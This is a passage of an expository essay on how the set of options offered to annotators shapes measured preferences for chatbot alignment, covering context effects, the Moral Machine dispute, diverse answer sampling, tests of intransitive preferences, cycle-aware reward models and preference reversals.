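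*Not Just for Consumers* (Trueblood, 2013) reported all three context effects in a single perceptual task, in which people judged which of three rectangles was largest. The attraction effect was small. The best decoys added about two percentage points to the target's share, and Frederick and colleagues could not reproduce the effect in a similar but shorter task.

*Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli* (Brendl, Atasoy and Samson, 2023) found a large effect without using numbers. People looked at photos of olive oil bottles and imagined buying one. They knew that bigger bottles cost more and that bottles of the same size cost the same, however much oil was inside. With two full bottles on offer, 57.5% chose the small one. When a partly filled small bottle stood between them, 80.1% chose the full small one. Adding a partly filled big bottle instead raised the full big one's share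 from 42.5% to 69.9%. The effect persisted when the researchers added price tags and when they rearranged the bottles in several ways.

But when the products differed in qualities such as color, the decoy reduced the target's share. Brendl and colleagues think the results differ because people can perceive one bottle as twice the size of another, but can't perceive green as twice red. Without such a scale, people may sort the options into categories instead. A shabby blue shirt could then make a nicer blue shirt beside it less appealing, and a white shirt would benefit.

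*The attraction effect in perceptual decision-making* (Rath and colleagues, 2025) offers another explanation, based on how clearly people see the dominance. Take a target rectangle 10 units wide and 5 high, a competitor 5 wide and 10 high, and a decoy 10 wide and 4 high. Compared by width and height, the target dominates the decoy and the competitor doesn't. But someone who judges by area compares 50, 50 and 40. Both larger rectangles beat the decoy equally easily, so the decoy gives neither an advantage.

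To test this, they designed star shapes that made it much easier to see that the target beat the decoy than that the competitor did. The stars produced an attraction effect even in a triangular layout, where earlier experiments with rectangles had found the opposite. This time, rectangles in that layout produced roughly no effect. The researchers measured how easily people saw dominance separately, by showing the shapes in pairs. Inferring it from the attraction effect would have made the explanation circular.

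It is not yet clear whether this restores the effect outside the laboratory. The hardest case to explain is a 2021 study of films by Trendl and colleagues, which met every condition that Huber's team had by then proposed and still found an effect of zero. Rath and colleagues suggest that such studies may have lacked a decoy clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. Their own experiments used only shapes, so they don't show that this explains the film result.

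The orange juice and restaurant experiments are the closest evidence here on judgments of text. People read short descriptions, and the decoy had no effect unless the descriptions came with numbers. Frederick and colleagues also list earlier experiments on political candidates, with attributes such as crime control and tax policy, and on romantic partners, with attributes such as honesty. Those are closer to questions of value, but they gave every attribute as a number. None of these experiments had people compare chatbot answers or resolve moral dilemmas.

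Adding a clumsy faith-based reply to the grief menu might make the good one look better by comparison, or it might put people off religious replies altogether. The olive oil result suggests looking first at length, because readers can see how long a reply is. The similarity effect seems the most likely of the three to occur with text, because it only requires that some replies appeal to the same people.

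### When an option is missing

The best-known dispute over a missing option concerns self-driving cars. Edmond Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Visitors had to choose between two outcomes, each of which killed someone. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) reports about 40 million such decisions from 233 countries and territories.

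The scenarios varied nine features, including the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether the car had to swerve. Visitors tended to spare people over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The young were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than the old. If exactly one side survives in each scenario, visitors spared the young about three times out of four.

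In *Life and Death Decisions of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray argued that the survey's format had produced the apparent preference for unequal treatment. Visitors who thought the car should ignore age had no way to say so. When Bigman and Gray added an option to treat people equally, people overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore age, gender and status. Awad and colleagues defended their survey in a reply published alongside the criticism.

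The two findings could both be right, but they conflict if people who want equal treatment choose at random when they have to pick. In that case, a 49-point gap requires at least 49% of people to favor the young, so at most 51% could want equal treatment, which is not an overwhelming majority. The samples may explain some of the mismatch, since the Moral Machine's visitors were volunteers and many were young men.

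But people who want equal treatment may still prefer sparing one group to sparing the other. Someone might think that cars should ignore age, but that if a car must choose by age, it should spare the child. That person ranks equal treatment first, sparing the young second and sparing the old third. The Moral Machine would correctly record that they prefer sparing the young to sparing the old, and Bigman and Gray's study would correctly record that they prefer equal treatment to both.

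The design of the Moral Machine also leaves some room for equal treatment. A visitor could decide that the car should always stay on course, whoever is in the way. Because the scenarios varied age and swerving separately, that visitor's choices would on average show no preference for the young. The same is true of a visitor who always saves the larger group, or who flips a coin. But visitors had to think of such a rule themselves and stick to it while looking at pictures that drew attention to who the victims were.

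"Treat them equally" isn't a neutral addition either. It doesn't tell the car what to do, since staying on course, choosing at random and saving the most lives all treat people equally in some sense. It is also easy to defend and seems to sit between two uncomfortable extremes, like the middle option in Simonson's experiments. Researchers could check how much of its appeal comes from the wording by offering the specific rules instead. The answers of people who choose "treat them equally" are a better guide to policy if those people also accept a car that picks its victim at random.

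The difference matters because lawmakers can choose rules that the website's two buttons don't offer. In 2017, Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled out distinctions by personal features such as age. If a survey only lets people choose which group to spare, the commission can't learn from it whether the public agrees.

### When the options are too alike

A menu can also leave out some values without anyone noticing, because its options all express much the same ones. Zhang and colleagues set out to measure this problem before they built Community Alignment.

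They used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. The prompts in their 15,000-person survey were everyday requests for things like travel tips or writing help. Each menu included the standard Llama answer, one answer at each end of a dimension, and a balanced one in between.

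The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. Almost all the models' English answers fell on the secular and self-expression side. Menus of four sampled answers usually had no traditional answer, and usually had none that leaned towards survival values. Raising the models' temperature, which makes their word choice more random, did not reliably help, since more varied wording can still express the same outlook.

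Participants' scores were far more spread out. In all five countries, including the United States, many people fell into each of the four combinations of values. Only 41% of human scores matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions.

That comparison probably overstates how much people's lasting values differ. Each participant answered 20 prompts, about 14 of which would have concerned these two dimensions. The main analysis dropped every prompt on which the participant picked the standard Llama answer, which Americans did 61% of the time. If that rate held for these prompts, an American's score on each dimension would be based on only about three picks, so scores would vary widely by chance alone.

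The menus may also have affected the center of the distribution. Scores clustered around "balanced", but every menu put the balanced answer between two extremes, where the compromise effect would favor it. A person who picked the traditional answer once and the secular answer once would also score as balanced. The team could separate these explanations by offering the balanced answer with only one of its neighbors. Neither problem affects the finding that the models' answers were narrow, because the team measured that directly.

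#### Making the answers differ

The proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer on a menu makes similar answers less likely to appear there. The researchers do this by asking one model to write all four answers at once and to "represent diverse values". Although the request doesn't name any particular values, the share of menus with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

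To find out whether this helps training, the team took prompts from PRISM, a dataset with 1,500 annotators, and gave each prompt three menus of answers. One came from sampling a single Llama model repeatedly. Another kept PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. The third came from the same Llama model when asked for diverse values. OpenAI's GPT-4o then played an annotator who always picked the answer closest to one given value, such as traditional values. The researchers trained language models on these picks and had GPT-4o judge whether the trained models expressed that value better than the originals did.

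The fine-tuned models barely beat the originals when trained on either of the first two kinds of menu, but won about 70 to 90% of the time when trained on the diverse menus. One model asked to vary its answers was therefore more useful than 21 models sampled independently. Even secular and self-expression values became easier to teach, although they were already common in ordinary menus. This makes sense because an annotator who prefers secular answers can't show that preference when all four answers are secular.

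GPT-4o is a much simpler annotator than a person. It chose answers according to one value at a time, and it also graded the results. On a hand-labeled sample, it chose the right answer 86% of the time for the traditional-secular dimension and 78% for the other dimension. The test gives good evidence that offering annotators similar answers prevents a model from learning a value they hold. It doesn't show how strongly human annotators would express such values if the options let them.

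Community Alignment applies the remedy with human annotators. For the first question in each conversation, they saw three deliberately varied answers and one standard Llama answer. The 3,603 annotators came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and about two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, so researchers can study the same person's choices across many sets of options.

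With this remedy, the values people can express depend largely on which answers a language model offers them. Even with the request for diversity, 40% of the test menus had no traditional answer. The tests also covered only two broad dimensions, so a value outside them could be missing from every menu without lowering the coverage figures. A developer could look for such gaps by letting some annotators write the answer they wanted, then checking how often the menu had offered anything like it.

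Spreading the answers out should also reduce vote splitting among near-duplicates. But it may increase compromise effects, because a menu with two extremes usually has a middle option. No selection of answers seems to avoid every context effect, so it would help to show the same answer on several menus and see whether its popularity changes.

### When the menu changes what a choice means

Amartya Sen argued in *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) that when people's choices shift after a change in the options offered, the shift can be perfectly reasonable rather than a distortion. Suppose a dinner guest is offered a basket with one apple left. She would like the apple but takes nothing, because she doesn't want to deprive someone else. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

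She never takes the first apple when it is the only one, but she sometimes does when a second is added. This pattern of choices breaks regularity, just as the one with the decoy beer does. But she isn't confused, because taking an apple when another is left is a different act from taking the last one, and she cares about the difference.

In another of Sen's examples, someone invited to tea by an acquaintance would rather accept than go home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, the person may prefer to go home. The tea is the same, but the person has learned something about the host from the larger menu. Huber and colleagues mention a similar case from 1974, in which a woman in a small town loses interest in a hat once the shop has a second, identical one, because someone else might buy it. They distinguish such cases from their decoys, which don't depend on any rule about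 what the rest of the menu should contain.

One response is to describe the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" and "taking an apple and leaving one" become two separate options, and the guest's preferences are consistent again. But if any difference can be added to the description, no choice could ever count as a mistake. An analyst could just as well separate "buying the $1.80 beer" from "buying the $1.80 beer when there is a worse one at the same price". In 1991 the philosopher John Broome proposed that two descriptions count as different options only if the difference between them could justify a preference. Depriving another guest meets that standard. The mere presence of a bad beer doesn't seem to, but someone has to make that judgment, because the choices alone don't show which differences could justify a preference.

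One way experiments can still narrow down the explanations is by removing any information people might get from the menu. Shoppers may reasonably assume that a store stocks what people buy, and Huber and colleagues suggest that this could draw some of them towards beers like the decoy. A student might likewise learn something about local housing from the nearby apartment in Simonson's study, even though nobody can rent it. To test this explanation, researchers can tell people that a computer drew the extra option at random. If the effect then disappears, people were probably learning from the menu, but if it persists, that explanation fails.

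Another approach is to change a detail that gives no one a reason to choose differently. In the gambling experiment by Frederick and colleagues, the decoy doubled the target's share when the odds were shown as percentages but had almost no effect when they were shown as shaded wheels. People in a related test read the wheels accurately, estimating a 73% chance as 71% on average and a 28% chance as 28%. Any reason the decoy gave people to choose the risky gamble therefore applied equally in both formats. An effect that depends on the format looks much more like an error than an expression of people's values. The dinner guest, by contrast, would presumably leave the last apple whether she saw the basket or read about it.

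The analyst can also show people both of their choices and ask whether they want to change one. The guest would stand by her choices and explain why. A shopper who bought the good beer from one menu and the cheap beer from another might want to change one choice, or might say that the two beers were always about equally good. Repeating the question is a poorer test, because people remember their earlier answers. When 93 of Huber's students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the effect was about 3 points instead of 9, and the researchers attributed the difference to students repeating their earlier answers.

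People's explanations for their choices also need checking, since Simonson's students seem to have used the decoy to find a choice they could defend. A stated reason is more convincing if it predicts choices on new menus. For example, a guest who says she never takes the last piece of fruit should also leave the last pear.

On these criteria, the shift in the self-driving car surveys looks more like the apple example than the beer example. When the only options are to spare the young or the old, picking the young may mean "if age has to decide it, save the child". When equal treatment is also available, picking the young means rejecting equal treatment. Someone can consistently spare the young in the first case and choose equal treatment in the second. To check this, a researcher could ask the people who switched what they would want from a car that cannot treat both sides equally.

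## Tests of whether preferences run in circles

Someone who would spare the child on one menu and choose equal treatment on another can still rank all the options consistently, but someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can't. Such circular preferences violate transitivity, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Utilities can't represent these preferences either, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

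A group's majority preferences can run in a circle even when no member's preferences are intransitive. Suppose three bereaved people rank a faith-based reply (A), a secular reply (B) and a suggestion to join a support group (C). Their rankings, from best to worst, are ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B (the first and third), two prefer B to C (the first and second), and two prefer C to A (the second and third). This group pattern is called a Condorcet cycle.

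A single person can produce the same numbers. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, describe a professor who lets a student suggest two meeting places and always picks the nearer one. She teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays. From nearest to farthest, the three possible places rank ABC from the first building, BCA from the second and CAB from the third. Over the term she picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, even though her preferences are transitive on any given day.

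If someone's preferences really were circular all the time, but they picked the wrong option by mistake in a third of their choices, their choices would also split two-thirds to one-third on every pair. We can't tell this person apart from the professor or the three mourners by the percentages alone.

### Tversky's gambles

Circular preferences can come from a rule that seems sensible. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, imagined an employer who cares more about intelligence than experience but doesn't trust small differences in IQ scores. Suppose three candidates have IQs of 120, 122 and 124, and six, four and two years of experience. If the employer ignores IQ gaps of up to 3 points, the first candidate beats the second on experience, and the second beats the third on experience. But the third beats the first on IQ, because a gap of 4 points counts.

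Tversky thought some people would choose between gambles in the same way, and offered them these five:

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize in dollars but showed the chance of winning only as the shaded part of a disc. Small differences in the chances were hard to see, so Tversky expected people to pick the bigger prize between neighboring gambles. The difference in the chances was obvious between a and e, so people might switch to the safer gamble.

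Tversky first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who seemed likely to show this pattern. To qualify, a student had to favor the bigger prize in at least three of the four neighboring pairs and prefer e to a. The eight came back weekly for five weeks and chose between the gambles in each of the ten possible pairs 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. They had to pick one gamble every time.

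The first participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. For six of the eight participants, the majority choices formed a circle somewhere, always in the direction Tversky had predicted. By Tversky's calculations, five of these results were statistically significant. Another participant described following almost exactly the predicted rule. Asked whether that rule could make his preferences intransitive, he answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

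Tversky selected the eight students using a separate set of choices, so the selection didn't create the circles in the main experiment. But because they were selected, we can't use their results to estimate how common circles are. Tversky also gave a short test to 36 unselected students, and 13 met the entry criterion. If all 36 had flipped coins, five or six would have met it. A student can also meet it without having circular preferences, for example by ranking the gambles e, a, b, c, d. With wider gaps between the chances, only 6 of the 36 met the criterion, and with narrower gaps between the prizes, 8 did. Those numbers are close to what coin flips would produce, so the pattern seems to depend on carefully spaced gambles.

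### Replacing the usual test

Tversky tested a condition called weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(A over B) ≥ 1/2 and P(B over C) ≥ 1/2, then P(A over C) ≥ 1/2

Tversky argued that inconsistency alone could not explain a violation. The professor is a counterexample, because she is never intransitive but still violates the condition by choosing A over C only a third of the time. Regenwetter and colleagues rejected the test mainly for this reason. They also objected that it ignores the size of a majority, treating 51% the same as 100%.

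Their alternative assumes that a person has some transitive ranking at every moment, but that the ranking can change between choices. P(A over B) is then the total probability of all the rankings that put A above B. For any one ranking, count 1 if A is above B, add 1 if B is above C, and subtract 1 if A is above C. The result is always 0 or 1. It can't be 2, because a ranking with A above B and B above C must also have A above C. Averaging over all of the person's rankings gives the triangle inequality:

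P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The two tests can disagree in either direction:

| Choices | A over B | B over C | A over C | Usual test | Triangle inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The professor, or the three mourners | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Passes (exactly 1) |
| A second professor | 90% | 90% | 70% | Passes | Fails (1.1) |
| Circular preferences, no mistakes | 100% | 100% | 0% | Fails | Fails (2) |

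No mixture of rankings can produce the choices of the second professor, another example from Regenwetter and colleagues, even though they look more consistent than the first professor's. If someone's choices come from a mixture of rankings, and they pick A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, they must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. With up to five options, choices fit some mixture of rankings exactly when every set of three satisfies the triangle inequality, which is the rule that sets this minimum.

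The inequality also applies to groups, so the three majorities in a Condorcet cycle can't add up to more than 200% if every member is transitive. The worked case reaches this limit with three majorities of two-thirds, which is the strongest evenly balanced cycle that transitive members can produce. If 75% of a group preferred A to B, 75% preferred B to C and 75% preferred C to A, some members would have to be intransitive.

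### The old data and the new

Tversky's first participant violates the inequality, since the sum for gambles a, d and e is 0.45 + 0.85 − 0.15 = 1.15. But with only 20 choices per pair, each share could easily be off by 10 percentage points. Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that chance would produce violations as large as this participant's about a third of the time. Six of Tversky's eight participants violated the inequality, but only one participant's result was clearly significant (p = 0.01), and another's was at the usual threshold (p = 0.05). In 1985, Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had tested Tversky's own condition with corrected statistics and also found only one significant violation.

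Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students, without selecting them first. The students chose among gambles from three sets: an updated version of Tversky's, one with equal average payouts, and one with prizes such as 40 movie rentals. They made every choice 20 times. Of the 54 results, one per student for each set, only 2 violated the inequality significantly, fewer than the 5% expected by chance.

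However, both violations came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01. This would rarely happen by chance, so the student may have had circular preferences, at least over gambles for money. The test can also miss people with circular preferences. In simulations, it detected 77% of patterns drawn at random from those that no mixture of rankings can produce. Milder violations would be harder to detect, and someone with permanently circular preferences who makes mistakes in a third of their choices would satisfy the inequality.

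The team also examined 107 older sets of results that pooled choices from many people. Twelve violated the inequality, four of them significantly, again about what chance would produce. This is weaker evidence about individuals, because preferences that run in opposite circles can cancel out when different people's choices are pooled. Of the few other studies with many repetitions per individual, one found no significant violations among five people, while another found four among 12 birds.

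Many researchers count how often a person's choices form a circle, but this is unreliable too. If the professor considered each pair on a separate, randomly chosen day, her three choices would form a circle a third of the time. In the new experiment, the two sets of results with significant violations contained 29 and 46 circles, but 12 of the sets without significant violations contained more than 29. Whether a person is classed as intransitive can therefore depend on the test. *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, for example, classed 18 of 30 participants as intransitive using an index intended to assess Tversky's condition.

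### The replies

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agreed that the evidence against transitivity was weak, but argued that the triangle inequality has a similar flaw. Suppose someone chooses between A and B, B and C, and A and C in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds they pick A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 they pick the reverse. Their choices are circular in every round, but they still satisfy the inequality. Overall, they pick A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% and A over C 34%, and 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, which is below the limit of 1.

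Birnbaum therefore recommends looking at each round as a whole, and asking each question twice per round to measure mistakes. The model assumes that a person has fixed preferences within a round and makes random errors. If e is the error rate for one question, the two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so answers that differ 18% of the time imply an error rate of 10%. With that error rate on all three questions, someone who always ranks A above B and B above C would pick A over B, B over C and C over A in only about 8% of rounds (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). If that circle turns up much more often, mistakes are not a good explanation. Nobody can apply this method to Tversky's experiment, because the surviving records don't show which choices belonged to the same round.

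The disagreement is partly about independence. Regenwetter and colleagues assume that a person's answers to different questions are independent, so they put many filler gambles between the questions. Birnbaum thinks that only the errors are independent, and argues that this fits the available data better. In their rebuttal, *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) objected that Birnbaum's later tests of independence had unknown false-positive rates and that the tests' results did not replicate within participants.

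The best evidence for real circles comes from lotteries designed to produce them. Suppose lottery A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7, with each amount equally likely. All three pay $5 on average. But A has a 5/9 chance of paying more than B, B has the same chance against C, and C has the same chance against A. Someone who always picks the lottery more likely to pay more will choose in a circle. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, built lotteries on this paradox and found that a circle could be the most common pattern of choices, even after considering explanations based on random but transitive choice. Birnbaum reanalyzed the data with the error model, and Butler (2020), in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?*, reports that the results generally supported the original finding.

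Some people seem to have circular preferences over some lotteries, but that doesn't tell us how often people have them over chatbot answers, which are rarely designed to produce cycles. With chatbot answers, a plausible cause is that people change criteria between comparisons. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (Amidei, 2020) gives the example of an annotator who prefers sentence 1 to 2 and 2 to 3 because of their grammar, but 3 to 1 because it is more fluent. Broad instructions such as "pick the better answer" allow annotators to switch criteria in this way.

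### Cycles among annotators

Reward models give each answer one score, so they can't represent a Condorcet cycle among annotators, just as utilities can't represent circular preferences in one person. In the worked case, the logit model gives all three replies the same score and predicts a 50/50 split on every pair, when the actual splits are 67/33. In practice, chance variation in training would probably give one reply a slightly higher score, and the language model would then learn to favor it for no good reason.

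Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, if there are no ties, a score that agrees with every majority exists exactly when the majorities contain no cycle. They also prove that any longer cycle contains a cycle of three answers, so checking every set of three is enough.

Their main theorem about cycles concerns a panel of at least three annotators who each rank n answers. Each annotator builds a ranking independently through a series of logit picks, all based on the same worths. If the answers' worths stay within fixed limits, then

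P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c1 · exp(−c2 · n)

where c1 and c2 are positive constants. As the answers multiply, a cycle becomes almost certain. When all the answers have equal worth, the same constants work for panels of any size. Otherwise they depend on the number of annotators and the range of worths.

With three annotators and three equally good answers, a cycle occurs only if the annotators hold the three rankings in the worked case, or those three reversed. That happens in 12 of 216 equally likely combinations, or 5.6%. But 20 such answers contain 1,140 sets of three, so we would expect about 63 cycles.

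Most of these cycles are noise, though. In the assumed model, preferences between two answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so most of the population favors the answer with the higher worth. Because worths are numbers and can be ranked, the population's majorities can't form a cycle. A panel's majorities can, because they may differ from the population's by chance. If three answers have worths of 4, 2 and 1, a panel of three annotators produces a cycle about 2.5% of the time, but a panel of 101 does so less than 0.1% of the time. Adding annotators gets rid of the cycles unless the answers are equally good. A reward model that learned the true worths would describe this population perfectly, even if a small panel's votes contained dozens of cycles.

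The assumption also leaves out lasting disagreement. In the model, everyone draws from the same distribution of rankings, so there are no separate religious and secular camps. If a third of the population held each ranking in the worked case, the cycle would persist however many annotators a developer hired. Some kinds of disagreement, however, don't produce cycles. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majorities can't form a cycle if the options lie along a line, such as from traditional to secular, and everyone prefers options closer to their own position. The worked case doesn't fit this pattern, because each reply is someone's last choice, and with three options on a line nobody puts the middle one last.

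The theorem can't establish how often annotators' majorities form cycles, so this has to be measured. Liu and colleagues report that about 6% of possible populations have a cycle over three answers, but this figure comes from a simulation that drew the shares of the six rankings at random. They also cite a real cycle found in a large electorate, which shows that such cycles exist but doesn't give a rate for chatbot answers.

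To measure how often preferences run in circles, researchers need the same group of people to judge all three pairs or rank all three answers. The best-of-four picks in Community Alignment aren't enough, even on prompts with ten annotators, because picking A doesn't reveal whether someone prefers B to C. The group also has to be large, since small panels and close votes produce cycles by chance. Cycles in AI judges' verdicts are evidence about those judges, so researchers should count them separately from cycles in human judgments.

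When an annotator compares three answers in pairs and must pick a winner each time, there are eight possible outcomes, and six of them are transitive. An annotator who flips coins will therefore look transitive 75% of the time. Amidei calculates that allowing ties lowers this to 48%. A low rate of circles under forced choice is therefore weak evidence that individual annotators have real preferences.

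### Models that allow cycles

A model can represent cycles if it scores pairs of answers instead of single answers. The General Preference Model, which other researchers introduced in 2025, represents each answer as a list of numbers. In the simplest version, each answer is a point on a circle, and the score for one answer against another depends on the angle from the first to the second:

score(A against B) = k · sin(angle of B − angle of A)

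Here k sets how strong the preferences are. If A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and k is 0.8, the score is 0.69 for A against B, for B against C and for C against A. The logistic function converts that score into a 67% chance that the first option in each pair wins, the same as in the worked case.

The simple version can't represent a fourth answer that beats all three. That answer would have to be less than half a turn behind each of them, which is impossible when they are spread evenly around the circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is still a cycle for which no answer can beat every member. They therefore add the circular score to the ordinary difference between two reward scores, so that the fourth answer only needs a high enough reward.

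Huang and colleagues report that their model consistently beat the Bradley-Terry model and the General Preference Model on RewardBench 2. For one small Google model, for example, the gain was 1.23%. They then used their model to train a language model with a new method that gradually introduces the circular score. The best win rates were 46.8% on Arena-Hard and 44.75% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than for language models trained by an older method with either of the other preference models. Because the training method also changed, this comparison doesn't show how much the preference model contributed.

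These gains are useful, but they are not good evidence that human preferences run in circles. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use AI judges rather than people. On RewardBench 2, the researchers highlight the improvement on ties, but an ordinary reward model can represent ties by giving answers equal scores. The extra flexibility might also help for reasons unrelated to cycles. The evidence they cite that real preferences are often circular includes Tversky's experiment, which looks much weaker after the reanalysis.

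Even when a model can represent a cycle, a chatbot still needs a way to choose which answer to give. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing at random, using a voting method called the maximal lottery. It sets the probabilities so that the answer drawn gets at least half the votes, on average, against any alternative. In the worked case, each reply has a probability of one-third. Against A, the lottery draws A itself (a tie, counted as 50%), B (which gets 33% of the votes) or C (which gets 67%), for an average of 50%.

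The probabilities are less intuitive when the majorities differ. Suppose A beats B with 55% of the votes, B beats C with 60%, and C beats A with 65%. The lottery then picks A a third of the time, B half the time and C a sixth of the time. C has the biggest win, but B gets the highest probability because it beats C and loses only narrowly to A.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that an existing method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates this lottery. In that method, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2024, each of two language models tries to write answers that people would prefer to the other's. In controlled experiments, Maura-Rivero's team found that its approach followed majorities and handled cycles more reliably than standard reward-model training, which can favor an answer with a better average ranking over one that a majority prefers to each alternative.

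Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, consider such a contest too pessimistic because it prepares each model for the worst possible opponent. In their method, the language model starts from one answer and repeatedly moves to another, favoring answers that people prefer to the current one. If one score per answer explains all the preferences, the result matches ordinary reward-model training. Koriyama and Liang prove that if preferences are only slightly circular, the first step roughly matches reward-model training and the second captures most of the correction for cycles, so two steps might be enough in practice.

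Liu and colleagues see random choice as a way to preserve minority preferences. They prove that Nash learning gives more than one answer only when no answer beats all the others, and that in their model such a winner becomes rare as the number of answers grows. But the second result depends on the same assumption about rankings as their theorem on cycles. If 51% of people want the faith-based reply and 49% want the secular one, there is no cycle, and Nash learning always gives the faith-based reply.

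Even when preferences form a cycle, the lottery doesn't match replies to the people who want them. Each of the three mourners would get their favorite reply a third of the time and their least favorite just as often. If the chatbot asked each mourner what kind of support they wanted, it could give all three their first choice.

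## Studies in which people both rate and choose

Preferences can also seem circular because people answer two kinds of question differently. For example, someone might choose to play bet B over bet A but put a higher price on A. If the choice and the prices both measure what the bets are worth to that person, A is worth both less and more than B. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

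Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, paired bets with about the same average payout. Each pair had a safe bet, such as a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and a long shot, such as a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they saw the bets one at a time and named a price for each.

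| Experiment | People | Price | Chose the safe bet, then priced the long shot higher | Chose the long shot, then priced the safe bet higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, imaginary bets | 173 | Lowest selling price | 83% | 6% |
| 2, imaginary bets | 66 | Highest buying price | 51% | 27% |
| 3, real money | 14 | Lowest selling price | 56% | 11% |

Each percentage is a share of the times people chose that kind of bet. People chose the safe bet a little over half the time in all three experiments.

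Carelessness can't explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out what results random errors would produce if choices and prices came from the same underlying preferences, and no error rates fitted the data. People weren't indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment, they marked how strongly they preferred each chosen bet, from 1 to 4, and the average for safe bets was 3.10 when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

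Lichtenstein and Slovic propose that people give weight to different attributes when they price bets than when they choose between them. Someone naming a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually not far enough. Choosing has no such starting point, because people can compare the two bets attribute by attribute. Results from the 49 pairs of bets in the second experiment support this. People chose the safe bet more often when the long shot's possible loss was larger relative to the safe bet's (a correlation of 0.82), but this had no comparable effect on prices. When the long shot's prize was larger relative to the safe bet's, more people priced the long shot above the safe bet (0.55), but this had no effect on their choices (−0.03).

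An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows how much one person's choices and prices can disagree. A student chose a 35/36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11/36 chance of winning 1,600 points all three times he was asked. Yet he priced the first bet at 400 points each time and the second at 500, 650 and 550. Both bets pay about 385 points on average.

Anyone who acted on those last answers would keep losing money. He would buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and sell that back for 400, ending up with no bet and 150 fewer points. In the third experiment, the researchers interviewed 11 participants and urged them to resolve their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three changed one only after hearing how they could lose money this way, and two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. So for most of them,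 at least one of the two answers was not a settled preference, even though they had already had a chance to review and revise their answers.

*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, by Lichtenstein and Slovic, also found the effect among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. It may also apply to the payments that Whitfill and Slocum collected for chatbot answers, because those payments are prices, and people may give extra weight to whatever is easiest to express in money.

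### Judging options together or one at a time

In the experiments with bets, people switched from choosing to pricing and, at the same time, from seeing two bets to seeing one. One participant whose preference had reversed said the long shot's worth changed when he saw it alone "because it wasn't being compared with something".

In 1996 the psychologist Christopher Hsee reported experiments that isolated the second change by asking everyone for prices. People imagined shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered, on average, $24 for the intact one or $20 for the torn one. People who saw both offered $19 for the intact one and $27 for the torn one.

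Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary until they see one with 20,000, but anyone can tell that a torn cover is a defect. People therefore give the number of entries more weight when they see the dictionaries together.

The same could happen with chatbot answers. Someone reading a single answer about a medicine may not notice that it leaves out a side effect until they see a second answer that includes it. Comparison improves the judgment in this case, but it can also draw attention to a difference in tone that nobody would notice otherwise. The bereaved woman will usually see only one reply, so if the aim is to predict how she will feel about it, judging it alone is closer to her situation.

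### Ranking and rating values

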